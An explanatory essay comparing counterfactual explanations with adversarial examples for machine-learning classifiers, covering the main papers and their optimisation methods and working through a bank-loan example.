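# Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples: how they overlap and how they differ

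## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples: two uses of a changed input

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated system to reach another decision about them. A bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that a higher income would have secured it. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Invisible changes to a photograph, for example, can make an image recognition program name the wrong animal. Counterfactual explanations come from research on making automated decisions understandable, and adversarial examples come from research on the security and reliability of software. In both cases, someone starts with an input to a model and looks for a similar input that produces a different output, and the same search method can often find either one.

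### The basic terms

Most of the systems in question are classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, the description of a case, to a class, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application, or "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph. Developers give a learning program many past cases with the right answers, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's answers mostly match, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability that a borrower will repay, and a cut-off then turns the score into a decision.

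In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2020) imagines a bank whose classifier uses only two facts about each applicant, salary and number of pets. Each applicant is a point on a chart, with pets along the bottom and salary up the side. The model approves everyone above a line across the chart and rejects everyone below it. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one decision to another. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 sits just below it and could cross by earning €1,000 more or getting two more pets. The same idea applies to real models, but nobody can draw their boundaries because they use far more than two facts; an image classifier may take in many thousands of pixel values.

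A model's answer can differ from the correct answer, which researchers call the true label. For a photograph of an animal, the true label is the animal in the picture, and for a loan application it might be whether the applicant would repay. True labels are often hard to obtain. People usually supply them for images, but Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, cautions that human judgement is only the best available approximation, since people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. A bank learns the true label of a loan only when the borrower repays or defaults, and it never learns the label for applicants it turned away. According to Freiesleben, some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree about them or because they describe nothing realistic.

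Whether two inputs count as close depends on a distance function, which measures how large a change to an input is. To compare a €1,000 change in salary with a change of two pets, someone has to decide how much weight to give each feature. A careless choice can make a person with 22 pets and €10,000 a year count as close to a person with no pets and the same income, although hardly anyone could feed 22 pets on that money.

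The last basic term is the data manifold, the region of possible inputs in which realistic cases lie. The 22-pet applicant is well outside it, as is anyone who lists a negative number of pets. Someone with four pets and €29,000 a year is realistic, even if none of the past cases was quite like that. Models have little or no training on inputs far from their past cases, so their answers there deserve little trust.

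### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions at a time when lawyers were arguing over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. Much of that argument assumed that explaining a decision means revealing the model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues doubted that this would help the people concerned, because a modern neural network can have more than ten million adjustable numbers, while human working memory holds around seven items. They suggested telling people about the facts a decision depended on, without revealing how the model works internally.

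Wachter and colleagues' standard example is a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score *p′* if those variables had had other specified values and all the remaining variables had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision. For example, the bank would presumably also have approved the loan at an income of a million pounds. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible.

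Wachter and colleagues took this idea of a smallest change from philosophy. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 used possible worlds, the different ways things might have gone, to explain how a sentence such as "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" can be true even though I didn't leave earlier. In their account, the sentence is true if I catch the train in the world most like the actual one among those where I left earlier. Wachter and colleagues start from the outcome instead, a "yes" from the bank, and look for the "closest possible world" in which it occurs. The explanation is whatever differs between that world and the actual one.

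Lewis conceded that his account never fully specifies what makes one world more similar to ours than another. The same problem arises in machine learning, where the distance function has to define similarity. Wachter and colleagues did not claim to know the right distance function for every case. They also saw that the closest world may be of little use to the person asking, for example if it involves a change that nobody can make. They therefore recommended giving people several counterfactuals, each describing a different way the decision could have gone in their favour.

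Some theories of knowledge hold that a person knows *p* only if they would not have believed *p* had *p* been false. Wachter and colleagues also adapt this condition to describe explanations. If a person would not have believed *p* had *q* been false, then *q* explains the belief, whether or not *q* has anything to do with *p* in reality. Their example is someone who thinks another person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, though it is a terrible reason for it. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes what a model's decision depends on, and it can be accurate even if the model has learned to rely on something irrelevant.

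Wachter and colleagues name three purposes for a counterfactual explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to alter the next one. The refused applicant now knows that a higher income would have changed the decision. If the bank has recorded the wrong income, the applicant has grounds for a challenge and doesn't need to check what may be tens of thousands of stored records to find the one that mattered. If the figure is right, the applicant can judge whether to reapply after a pay rise. A single explanation need not serve all three purposes. An applicant who hears that the model would have accepted someone ten years younger may have grounds for a complaint, but can't use that information to change the next decision.

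### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples have a less philosophical history. Engineers have long worried about how software behaves in unforeseen conditions, and by 2004 some researchers were studying how an adversary might manipulate the inputs of simple statistical classifiers. The subject stayed small for years because, according to Goodfellow, machine learning models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that few people cared about their mistakes on strange ones. That changed around 2013, when models began to match human performance on several benchmark tasks and their remaining mistakes became surprising.

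In late 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could consistently make a neural network misclassify images it had handled well. They adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the probability that the network gave to another class. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, named the altered images "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues found similar attacks at about the same time and published slightly earlier. Szegedy's group also noticed that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data, so the fault did not lie in one badly built model.

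In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each pixel value, they calculated whether a slight increase or decrease would do more to push the model towards error, then shifted the value in that direction by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looked the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

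Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's score. Shifting one pixel has a negligible effect, but an image contains many pixels, and the effects add up when every shift pushes the score the same way. Other researchers have since proposed rival explanations, and the matter was still in dispute when Freiesleben reviewed it. The effect is easy to reproduce. With larger shifts, which still left the images readable to people, the same procedure caused one network to misread 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits.

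The alteration moves the panda photograph across a decision boundary, like the one in the loan chart, but the photograph's true label is still "panda." Researchers have used the term "adversarial example" in several ways, and Goodfellow no longer requires the alteration to be small, but a mistake by the model, or at least an attempt to cause one, is still central to the term's meaning.

### The salary and the pets

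Freiesleben uses a bank loan example to illustrate both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. In the fuller version, a woman applies for a loan through the bank's online portal, which asks for her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets. The system rejects her application, and she wants to know why. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have got the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer open loan.

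The system also approves the loan if she declares two more pets than she has. The bank will probably never ask her for proof.

On the chart these changes look alike because each moves the applicant's point across the decision boundary, but they affect her differently. A higher salary and a smaller debt make her better able to repay, so the correct answer may well change along with the model's. Listing two pets she doesn't have does nothing for her finances, and buying them to make the form truthful would leave her slightly worse off. If she was going to default before, she still will, and the bank has approved a loan that it should have refused.

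The pets example can be an explanation as well as an attack. If the bank truthfully told the applicant that two more pets would have changed the result, that would be a counterfactual explanation too. It would embarrass the bank by showing that the decision depended on something with no obvious bearing on whether she can repay. She could use this information to contest the refusal, and someone else could use it to commit fraud.

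Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap when they first proposed counterfactual explanations. They were looking for ways to compute them on large image classifiers, and found that the security literature already had tools for computing "adversarial perturbations", the changes that turn an ordinary input into an adversarial example. One such tool, a 2016 method called DeepFool, defines the perturbation of an image as the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer. With the right distance function, finding it is the same as finding the closest possible world in which the answer differs. Wachter and colleagues had reservations, because most attack methods spread tiny changes over many variables, which makes the explanation unreadable. The altered images also seemed to fall slightly outside the space of real ones, so the world they depict may be close but not possible. They still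 concluded that DeepFool's perturbation is "a counterfactual by a different name". Its definition leaves out the true label and the purpose of the person running the search, which were the only differences between the honest applicant and the one who invented pets.

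## The search that produces both

Researchers usually cannot find the exact smallest change that reverses a large neural network's decision, because the decision boundary has no simple formula. In both fields, they instead solve nearly the same easier problem.

### Computing a counterfactual explanation

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

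λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's actual data, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered data, and *y′* is the score that would produce the other decision. The first term measures how far the model's score is from *y′*, and the second is the distance function. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching *y′* relative to staying close to *x*. If λ is tiny, the best *x′* is almost identical to *x*, and the decision doesn't change.

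No single λ suits every model and every applicant, so Wachter and colleagues try a series of values. They find the best *x′* for one value of λ and check its score. If the score is too far from *y′*, they raise λ and solve again, repeating until the score is close enough.

The search for the best *x′* reuses the tools that train models. During training, a program called an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. In this search, the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the case instead. It uses the gradient, a list showing, for each feature, how quickly the score would rise if that feature rose slightly. Wachter and colleagues use a common optimiser called Adam, but report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well. Whoever runs this search needs access to the gradient.

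This kind of optimiser can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different random starting values and keep the best result. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which the other results can supply.

The distance function strongly affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues first tried squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of the changes, on a model that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One point of grade average counted as much as one point on the exam, although grade averages vary over a much narrower range, so one student's counterfactual moved the grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4 and the exam score by only about two points. They recommend the L1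 distance instead, which adds up the sizes of the changes, and they divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. The L1 distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read.

### Two attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks look for a change δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

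*d*(*x*, *x* + δ) + *c* · ℓ(*x* + δ)

The penalty ℓ is zero or less exactly when the model assigns the class that the attacker wants, and each pixel must stay within its valid range. As in Wachter and colleagues' formula, one term measures distance, another measures how far the model is from the desired answer, and a number, here *c*, sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner also use Adam and several random starting points. They look for the smallest *c* that changes the decision, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, including on networks with the defence.

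Wachter and colleagues' squared penalty grows whenever the score misses the target, including when it overshoots. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and chose one based on how far the desired class's score falls below the highest score of any other class, so it is zero once the desired class scores highest. With the best of the seven, the search found changes about a third the size of those it found with the worst. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy's group had already posed the same general problem in 2013, minimising a weighted sum of distance and classification loss, with the weight on the distance.

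DeepFool takes a more geometric route. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant: *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is then a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is straight across. The change that gets there is

−*f*(*x*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A neural network's boundary is curved, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the network as if it were linear around the current input, take the step that this formula gives, and repeat from the new position until the decision changes. They then lengthen the total change by 2% to make sure it ends on the other side. Each step looks only at the immediate surroundings, so the method may miss the shortest change, but the changes it finds are very small.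 For GoogLeNet, the network that took a panda for a gibbon, the average change was about 0.2% of the length of the image, if one treats the image as a long list of pixel values. The one-step method behind the panda picture needed 4.7%.

### A loan with three features

Suppose that a bank scores applicants as follows:

2 × income − open loans + 2 × declared pets − 1.8

Each feature is in standard units, so 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant who is average on all three features scores −1.8, so the bank refuses the loan.

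The weights are 2, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 9. DeepFool's formula multiplies each weight by 1.8/9, or 0.2, which raises income by 0.4, lowers open loans by 0.2 and raises declared pets by 0.4. This brings the score to exactly 0. The change has a Euclidean length of √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.6, and no shorter change would bring the score to 0. Income and declared pets each supply 0.8 of the missing 1.8 points.

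Under the L1 distance, the smallest change that gets approval alters only the features with the largest weights. Raising either income or declared pets by 0.9 is enough, as is any mixture of the two that adds up to 0.9. All these changes have the same distance, so the formula ranks them equally. The bank could print the income change as advice, but the pets change would show an applicant what to lie about. Repeated searches from random starting points could return both, and Wachter and colleagues' procedure would list them as alternative explanations. Whether approval would be a mistake in either case depends on the true label. Freiesleben uses that label to separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, but the formula doesn't include it.

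### When the formulas give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when Wachter and colleagues' search and the two attacks agree. They assume that the score is linear, at least near the applicant, and they use squared Euclidean distance. They also put λ on the distance instead of the score:

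(*f*(*x′*) − *s*)² + λ‖δ‖²

Here *s* is the target score, and δ is the change from *x* to *x′*. Their λ is the inverse of Wachter and colleagues' λ, so it has to fall, not rise, to bring the score to its target. (Their text still has it rising, which fits only the original formula.)

Let *m* be the score that the applicant still needs. A change δ raises a linear score by *w*·δ, so the quantity to minimise is (*w*·δ − *m*)² + λ‖δ‖². Any part of δ at right angles to *w* adds length without raising the score, and the best δ is therefore some multiple of the weights, *t*·*w*. Putting that into the formula gives

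(*t*‖*w*‖² − *m*)² + λ*t*²‖*w*‖²

which is smallest when *t* = *m*/(λ + ‖*w*‖²). The best change is therefore

δ = *m* · *w* / (λ + ‖*w*‖²)

As λ approaches 0, this becomes *m*·*w*/‖*w*‖². If the target score is 0, then *m* is −*f*(*x*), and the result is exactly DeepFool's step.

In the loan example, *m* is 1.8 and ‖*w*‖² is 9. With λ = 9, the applicant gets halfway, to a score of −0.9. With λ = 1 the score reaches −0.18, and with λ = 0.1, about −0.02. Every positive λ leaves the applicant short of a score of zero, so whoever runs the search has to accept a small miss or go slightly further than the solution, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do.

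Carlini and Wagner's attack moves in the same direction. For a linear score with two classes, it changes the input by *c*·*w* while the applicant remains on the wrong side of the boundary, and it reaches the boundary when *c* = *m*/‖*w*‖², which is 0.2 in the loan example. Their binary search approaches this value because it is the smallest *c* that changes the decision.

An earlier version, which Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) released under the same title, contains an error here. In its appendix, they left out a factor of 1/λ when they inverted a matrix. They then solved for an "optimal" λ at which the search would reach the target exactly, and got ‖*w*‖²/(‖*w*‖² − 1), which is 1.125 in the loan example. With the correct formula, this λ gives a score of −0.2, and the bank still refuses the loan. They noticed that their optimal λ could be negative, which would reward distance instead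 of penalising it, but they kept the result. The 2022 AISTATS version restores the missing factor and replaces the optimal λ with the limit as λ approaches 0. The equivalence still holds because the change they derived with the wrong λ, *m*·*w*/‖*w*‖², is the correct limit.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far apart the answers can be when λ has not reached its limit. The bounds are valid but can be very loose. In the loan example with λ = 1, the search and DeepFool give answers 0.06 apart, while the bound is 4.8. The bound grows as λ falls, even though the two answers converge. This happens because the derivation allows for the largest possible difference in any direction, but both methods move only along *w*.

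### Searching among realistic cases

These three methods can change features in any combination, so they may produce a description that fits no real person. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, describe a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree. According to one method, she could get a loan by raising her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and paying off three of her five other loans.

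Their own method, C-CHVAE, keeps the search close to the data manifold. They first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, on past cases. The encoder compresses a person's data into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a full description. The possible lists make up the latent space. Because the decoder is trained to produce descriptions like those in the past cases, a small move in latent space usually leads to another realistic description.

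To explain a decision, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci encode the applicant's data, shift the latent numbers slightly, decode the result and run the classifier on it. They look for the smallest shift that changes the decision. The distance is the length of the shift in latent space, so nobody has to decide how a change of occupation compares with a change in savings. Features that the applicant can't change, such as age, keep their values. These features also influence the encoding, which steers the search towards people who are similar in those respects. The search needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradient.

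Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already used almost the same search as an attack. They train a generator, which turns lists of random numbers into realistic images or other inputs, and an inverter, which finds the list that corresponds to a given input. They apply several small random shifts to that list, generate an input from each shifted list and query the classifier. If none of these inputs changes the classifier's decision, they try slightly longer shifts. If some do, they return the one whose list is closest to the original input's list. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant of the search that is about four times as fast. It also notes that, on handwritten digits, the method altered pixels around the relevant parts of the image instead of adding noise in arbitrary places.

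Zhao, Dua and Singh use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns by competing with a second network trained to recognise its fakes. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that researchers have used both kinds of network to produce counterfactual explanations. The choice of network therefore doesn't separate attacks from explanations.

Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) show that the two latent-space methods minimise the same quantity if they use the same networks and no feature has to stay fixed. The proof is by substitution. C-CHVAE minimises the length of the latent shift, which equals the distance between the old and new latent points that Zhao, Dua and Singh minimise. The result does not require the classifier to be linear.

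Even so, the two searches can return different answers, because each draws its shifts at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the difference with a constant *L*, which limits how much the generated input can change for each unit of movement in latent space. If the searches succeed at latent distances *r*₁ and *r*₂, their answers differ by at most *L*(*r*₁ + *r*₂). The bound only guarantees that both answers are fairly close to the same starting point. They could still lie in opposite directions from it, with one raising the applicant's income and the other cutting the number of loans.

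### What happened on real data

To see how similar the methods are in practice, Pawelczyk and colleagues ran all five on three public datasets. Adult contains records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict a bail decision. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression model, which converts a linear score into a probability, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. They then looked for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one.

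They first checked their bounds, and no pair of answers violated them. For logistic regression, this mainly checks the calculations, because the score is linear and the gradient bounds must hold. The neural networks are a harder test because their bounds rely on a linear approximation, but passing it means less if the bounds are loose.

Their second, more direct measure was how often a counterfactual and an adversarial example for the same person nearly coincided. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and counted a pair as a match if the root mean square difference across features was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, depending on how strict the test was. Wachter and colleagues' search often matched DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, even at strict thresholds. C-CHVAE matched the natural adversarial examples more often than it matched the gradient-based attacks.

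They also compared the changes by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two methods order the features. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table gives the averages, with ranges where there are several pairs of methods.

| Dataset and model | Wachter and colleagues' search against the two gradient-based attacks | C-CHVAE against natural adversarial examples | Pairs that mix the two families |
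|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88–0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93–0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

On all three datasets, explanation methods agreed more closely with attacks that search in the same way than with attacks from the other family. Wachter and colleagues' method was closer to DeepFool than to natural adversarial examples, while the reverse was true of C-CHVAE. The gap is smallest for logistic regression on Adult, where some pairs from different families reach 0.86 and the lowest value for a pair from the same family is 0.90. For these methods, how the search works is a better guide to the result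 than whether it was designed to explain a decision or to attack a model.

The way Pawelczyk and colleagues set up the comparison also made the methods more alike, most clearly for the latent-space pair, C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples. They gave both methods the same encoder and decoder, whereas the original methods use different kinds of generative model. The correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 therefore show that two nearly identical searches through the same latent space give nearly identical results, but not how similar the two methods would be if each used the networks its designers intended.

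They also used Euclidean distance throughout, while Wachter and colleagues recommend a version of L1. In the loan example, the Euclidean search changes three features and the L1 search changes only one. An attacker could also choose L1, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain how to adapt DeepFool to other distances. The searches are therefore equivalent when they use the same distance, but the two fields often use different ones.

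Finally, Pawelczyk and colleagues treated every feature as changeable, even those, such as age, that no applicant can alter. They point out that their analysis can accommodate fixed features, which is true if both searches fix the same ones. A bank and an attacker would probably fix different ones. If the bank in the loan example leaves pets out of its advice, the smallest Euclidean change raises income by 0.72 and lowers loans by 0.36. An attacker who knows that the bank verifies income and loans can change only the declared pets, by 0.9. The two changes then have no feature in common, although the formula and the model are the same.

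On the neural networks, the agreement between Wachter and colleagues' search and the gradient-based attacks was 0.92 to 0.98, which is probably the strongest evidence in the table. The derivation did not guarantee this agreement, because the networks are not linear. But they are very small, and image classifiers with millions of weights may behave differently.

### Reasons and changes

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, found a connection that does not depend on gradients or linearity. They describe the model in formal logic and assume that each feature takes one of a limited number of values. In their terms, an explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a decision whatever the other features are. This is a sufficient reason for the decision, which differs from a counterfactual explanation. A counterexample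 is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different decision.

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has proof of income (A) and either a guarantor (B) or collateral (C). If an applicant has none of these, there are two sufficient reasons for the refusal: the missing proof of income, {A}, and the lack of both a guarantor and collateral, {B, C}. Either would lead to refusal on its own. The minimal changes that would lead to approval are {A, B} and {A, C}.

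Each change includes at least one item from each reason. The change {A, B} takes A from the first reason and B from the second, and {A, C} takes A from the first and C from the second. Mathematicians say that such a set "hits" the others. One can find every minimal change by choosing an item from each reason and dropping any that are unnecessary. The same procedure also recovers the reasons from the changes. Choosing an item from each of {A, B} and {A, C} gives either A alone or B and C together, which are the two reasons for refusal.

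Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, an applicant could match both an explanation and a counterexample, and the model would have to refuse and approve the same person. In one of their examples, a set of rules predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. An expected wait of more than an hour is enough for the prediction "no", so every sufficient reason for "yes" has to include a shorter expected wait.

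Ignatiev and colleagues construct an adversarial example for an input by taking the closest counterexample, changing the features it specifies and keeping the rest of the input the same. They define an adversarial example as the nearest input with a different prediction, without reference to the true label, so the result is also a counterfactual. Their method requires a logical description of the model and a program that can work out what follows from it, but it can guarantee finding an adversarial example if one exists, which most gradient-based attacks cannot.

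The duality also shows how much a single counterfactual leaves out. If the bank tells the refused applicant only that proof of income and a guarantor would have been enough, the applicant can't know whether the guarantor was essential or collateral would have worked instead. The applicant could find out from the complete list of minimal changes, because it determines all the reasons for the refusal.

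## What distinguishes an explanation from an attack

The same search can produce useful advice for a loan applicant, a lie for a fraudster or a photograph that fools an image classifier. Researchers disagree about what separates these results. Some distinguish them by the changed input or its features, others by the purpose of the search or how someone presents the result.

### Distance and possible worlds

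Wachter and colleagues had reservations about using attack methods for explanations because the methods alter too many variables and may produce images that don't come from a possible world. They considered it at least as important for an image to come from a possible world as to stay close to the original. They added that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers could better describe what natural images have in common.

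Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. If attacks failed as explanations only because they alter too many variables, an attack that alters a single pixel should make a good explanation. Browne and Swift cite experiments in which changing one pixel was usually enough to make a network choose at least one wrong class, but seeing which pixel changed doesn't help anyone understand the decision. Attacks also don't always depict impossible worlds, since some altered images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout with a cheap camera.

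The one-pixel attack shows that a short list of changes is not enough for an explanation. The printed images are weaker evidence, because they show that someone can make such an image, while Wachter and colleagues were concerned with whether it resembles the images a classifier normally receives. Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise would be unlikely to arise by chance. But resemblance to real cases is not enough for an explanation either, because an applicant with two invented pets looks ordinary on the form.

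Freiesleben doubts that a better distance function would remove the problem. In the best-known attacks, the altered image looks almost identical to the original, so a function that matched human perception would also assign the two a small distance, and the search would still find the altered image.

### The meaning of the features

Browne and Swift argue that an explanation differs from an attack in whether its features mean something to the person receiving it. Mathematically, they point out, a list of pixel values is no different from a list of incomes and ages. Wachter and colleagues' examples use features that people understand and can discuss, such as income, grade average and body mass index. A counterfactual built from such features is informative even when it is alarming. If rejected applicants are told that a hiring system would have accepted them had they been of another race,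 they learn something about the decision and have a reason to disregard it. In an image classifier, the same calculation might show that the model would not have detected a building if one pixel had been slightly redder, which a person can't connect to anything they understand.

They suggest that image classifiers could have useful counterfactuals if researchers could work out what the units inside a network respond to. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a unit that generally responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". They also note that the early evidence for such units was uneven. Researchers had found one unit that responded to several kinds of sports ball, but another that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

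Freiesleben objects that the use of meaningful features no longer separates the two fields. Some researchers attack models that use meaningful features by altering the ones that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Others have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images without first translating the pixels into concepts. If meaning were the only difference, he argues, people who attack models of tabular data could use the methods for counterfactual explanations, yet they have developed their own.

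That last argument is weak, because researchers may develop new methods for many reasons. The pets example is a better objection. Everybody knows what a pet is, and an applicant can still use the feature to get a loan she won't repay. Browne and Swift have identified something an explanation needs, but attacks can have it too.

### Aims and presentation

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, review 39 papers that propose ways to generate counterfactuals. They regard adversarial learning as closely related but insist that the terms are "not interchangeable", because the two fields solve nearly the same optimisation problem for different purposes. An attacker often wants an invisible change that moves the input well past the decision boundary, so that the model is confidently wrong. An explanation should alter few features and alter them noticeably.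 They mention single-pixel attacks as an exception to this contrast, since those attacks also alter very little of the input. They add that research on attacks rarely considers whether an input is realistic or whether a person could bring the change about.

These are fair descriptions of what most people in each field do, but the aims can overlap. Zhao, Dua and Singh's attack, for instance, is designed to find realistic inputs. In Freiesleben's more general cases, an applicant may ask for a counterfactual in order to deceive the bank, an attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect, and a developer may use either kind of input to find faults in a model.

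According to Freiesleben, Grath and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2018, in work on explaining credit decisions: a counterfactual explanation informs people about a change, while an adversarial example hides it. Freiesleben agrees but thinks this difference concerns presentation. The altered data would be the same whether a bank printed "two more pets" in a letter to the applicant or the applicant quietly typed it into the form.

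He also rules out intentions as the basis for a definition, which he thinks should be "universal, objective, and independent of the agent's intentions". This is reasonable if the aim is to classify inputs, since an input doesn't change when it passes from a bank clerk to a fraudster. But an attack is something a person does, and people often define actions partly by intention. A false statement, for example, is a lie only if the speaker means to deceive. Freiesleben's definitions can therefore be used to identify inputs that would be useful for attacking a model, but not to determine whether someone has attacked one.

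### Freiesleben's definitions

He starts with a model *f*, an input *x* and a distance function *d*, and distinguishes four kinds of input:

- An alternative is any input *x′* that the model decides differently: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative that is also within a chosen distance ε of the original: *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε.
- A counterfactual is an alternative for which *d*(*x*, *x′*) is as small as possible.
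- An adversarial example is an ε-alternative that the model gets wrong: *f*(*x′*) also differs from the true label of *x′*.

An adversarial example must be misclassified, which is not required of a counterfactual. A counterfactual becomes a counterfactual explanation only if someone presents it in a way a person can understand, so Browne and Swift's concern with meaning applies again here.

Freiesleben supports the condition about the true label with a thought experiment about an image classifier that gives the correct answer for every input that has one. Starting from a handwritten 3, the search can still find the nearest image that the model classifies as a 9. Because the model is always right, that image does show a 9, though it looks much like the original 3. The perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

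The conclusion depends on what "adversarial example" means. The definition behind DeepFool requires only the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, so the image of the 9 qualifies. Freiesleben replies that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. His view mostly matches common usage. The thought experiment shows that many people already take the term to require misclassification, but someone who uses the term differently need not accept that condition.

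Freiesleben's other condition, which he considers less important, concerns closeness. Attackers don't need the nearest input, and one further past the boundary may suit them better because it is more likely to fool other models too. An explanation that isn't the nearest can mislead. Suppose a bank would approve a woman if she earned €5,000 more, and that gender has no effect on its model. The bank could also truthfully tell her that it would approve her if she were a man and earned €5,000 more, but she would then conclude that her gender had counted against her.

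Taken strictly, this condition excludes much of what people call counterfactual explanations, including most of the varied sets that Wachter and colleagues recommend. Freiesleben accepts that more distant alternatives may still be relevant explanations. His claim that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does also has a technical gap. If a bank approves every score of at least 0, an approved applicant has no nearest refusal, because for any refused input there is another refused input slightly closer to the boundary.

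Freiesleben explains why the usual search formula, which contains no term for the true label, tends to produce mistakes on images but sensible advice on loans. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and training images from different classes lie far apart, but the model still assigns every point in between to one of a limited number of classes. A nearby input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike the model's training cases, so its answer there is unreliable. Tabular data usually has far fewer features, with simpler relationships between them. Developers can more easily build background knowledge into the models, and many search methods keep the result realistic. This account predicts where mistakes will be common, but even a very simple model can produce them if it relies on the wrong feature.

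### A truth rule for the loan example

The bank with three features approves an applicant when

2 × income − open loans + 2 × declared pets − 1.8

is at least 0. Suppose that, in reality, an applicant repays when

2 × income − open loans − 1.8

is at least 0. This truth rule is the same as the model without the pets. An applicant who is average in every respect scores −1.8 on both, so the bank is right to refuse her. Three changes would each win approval:

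| Change | Model's score | Truth rule | Euclidean distance | L1 distance | Would the applicant repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +0.4, loans −0.2, pets +0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| Income +0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Pets +0.9 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |

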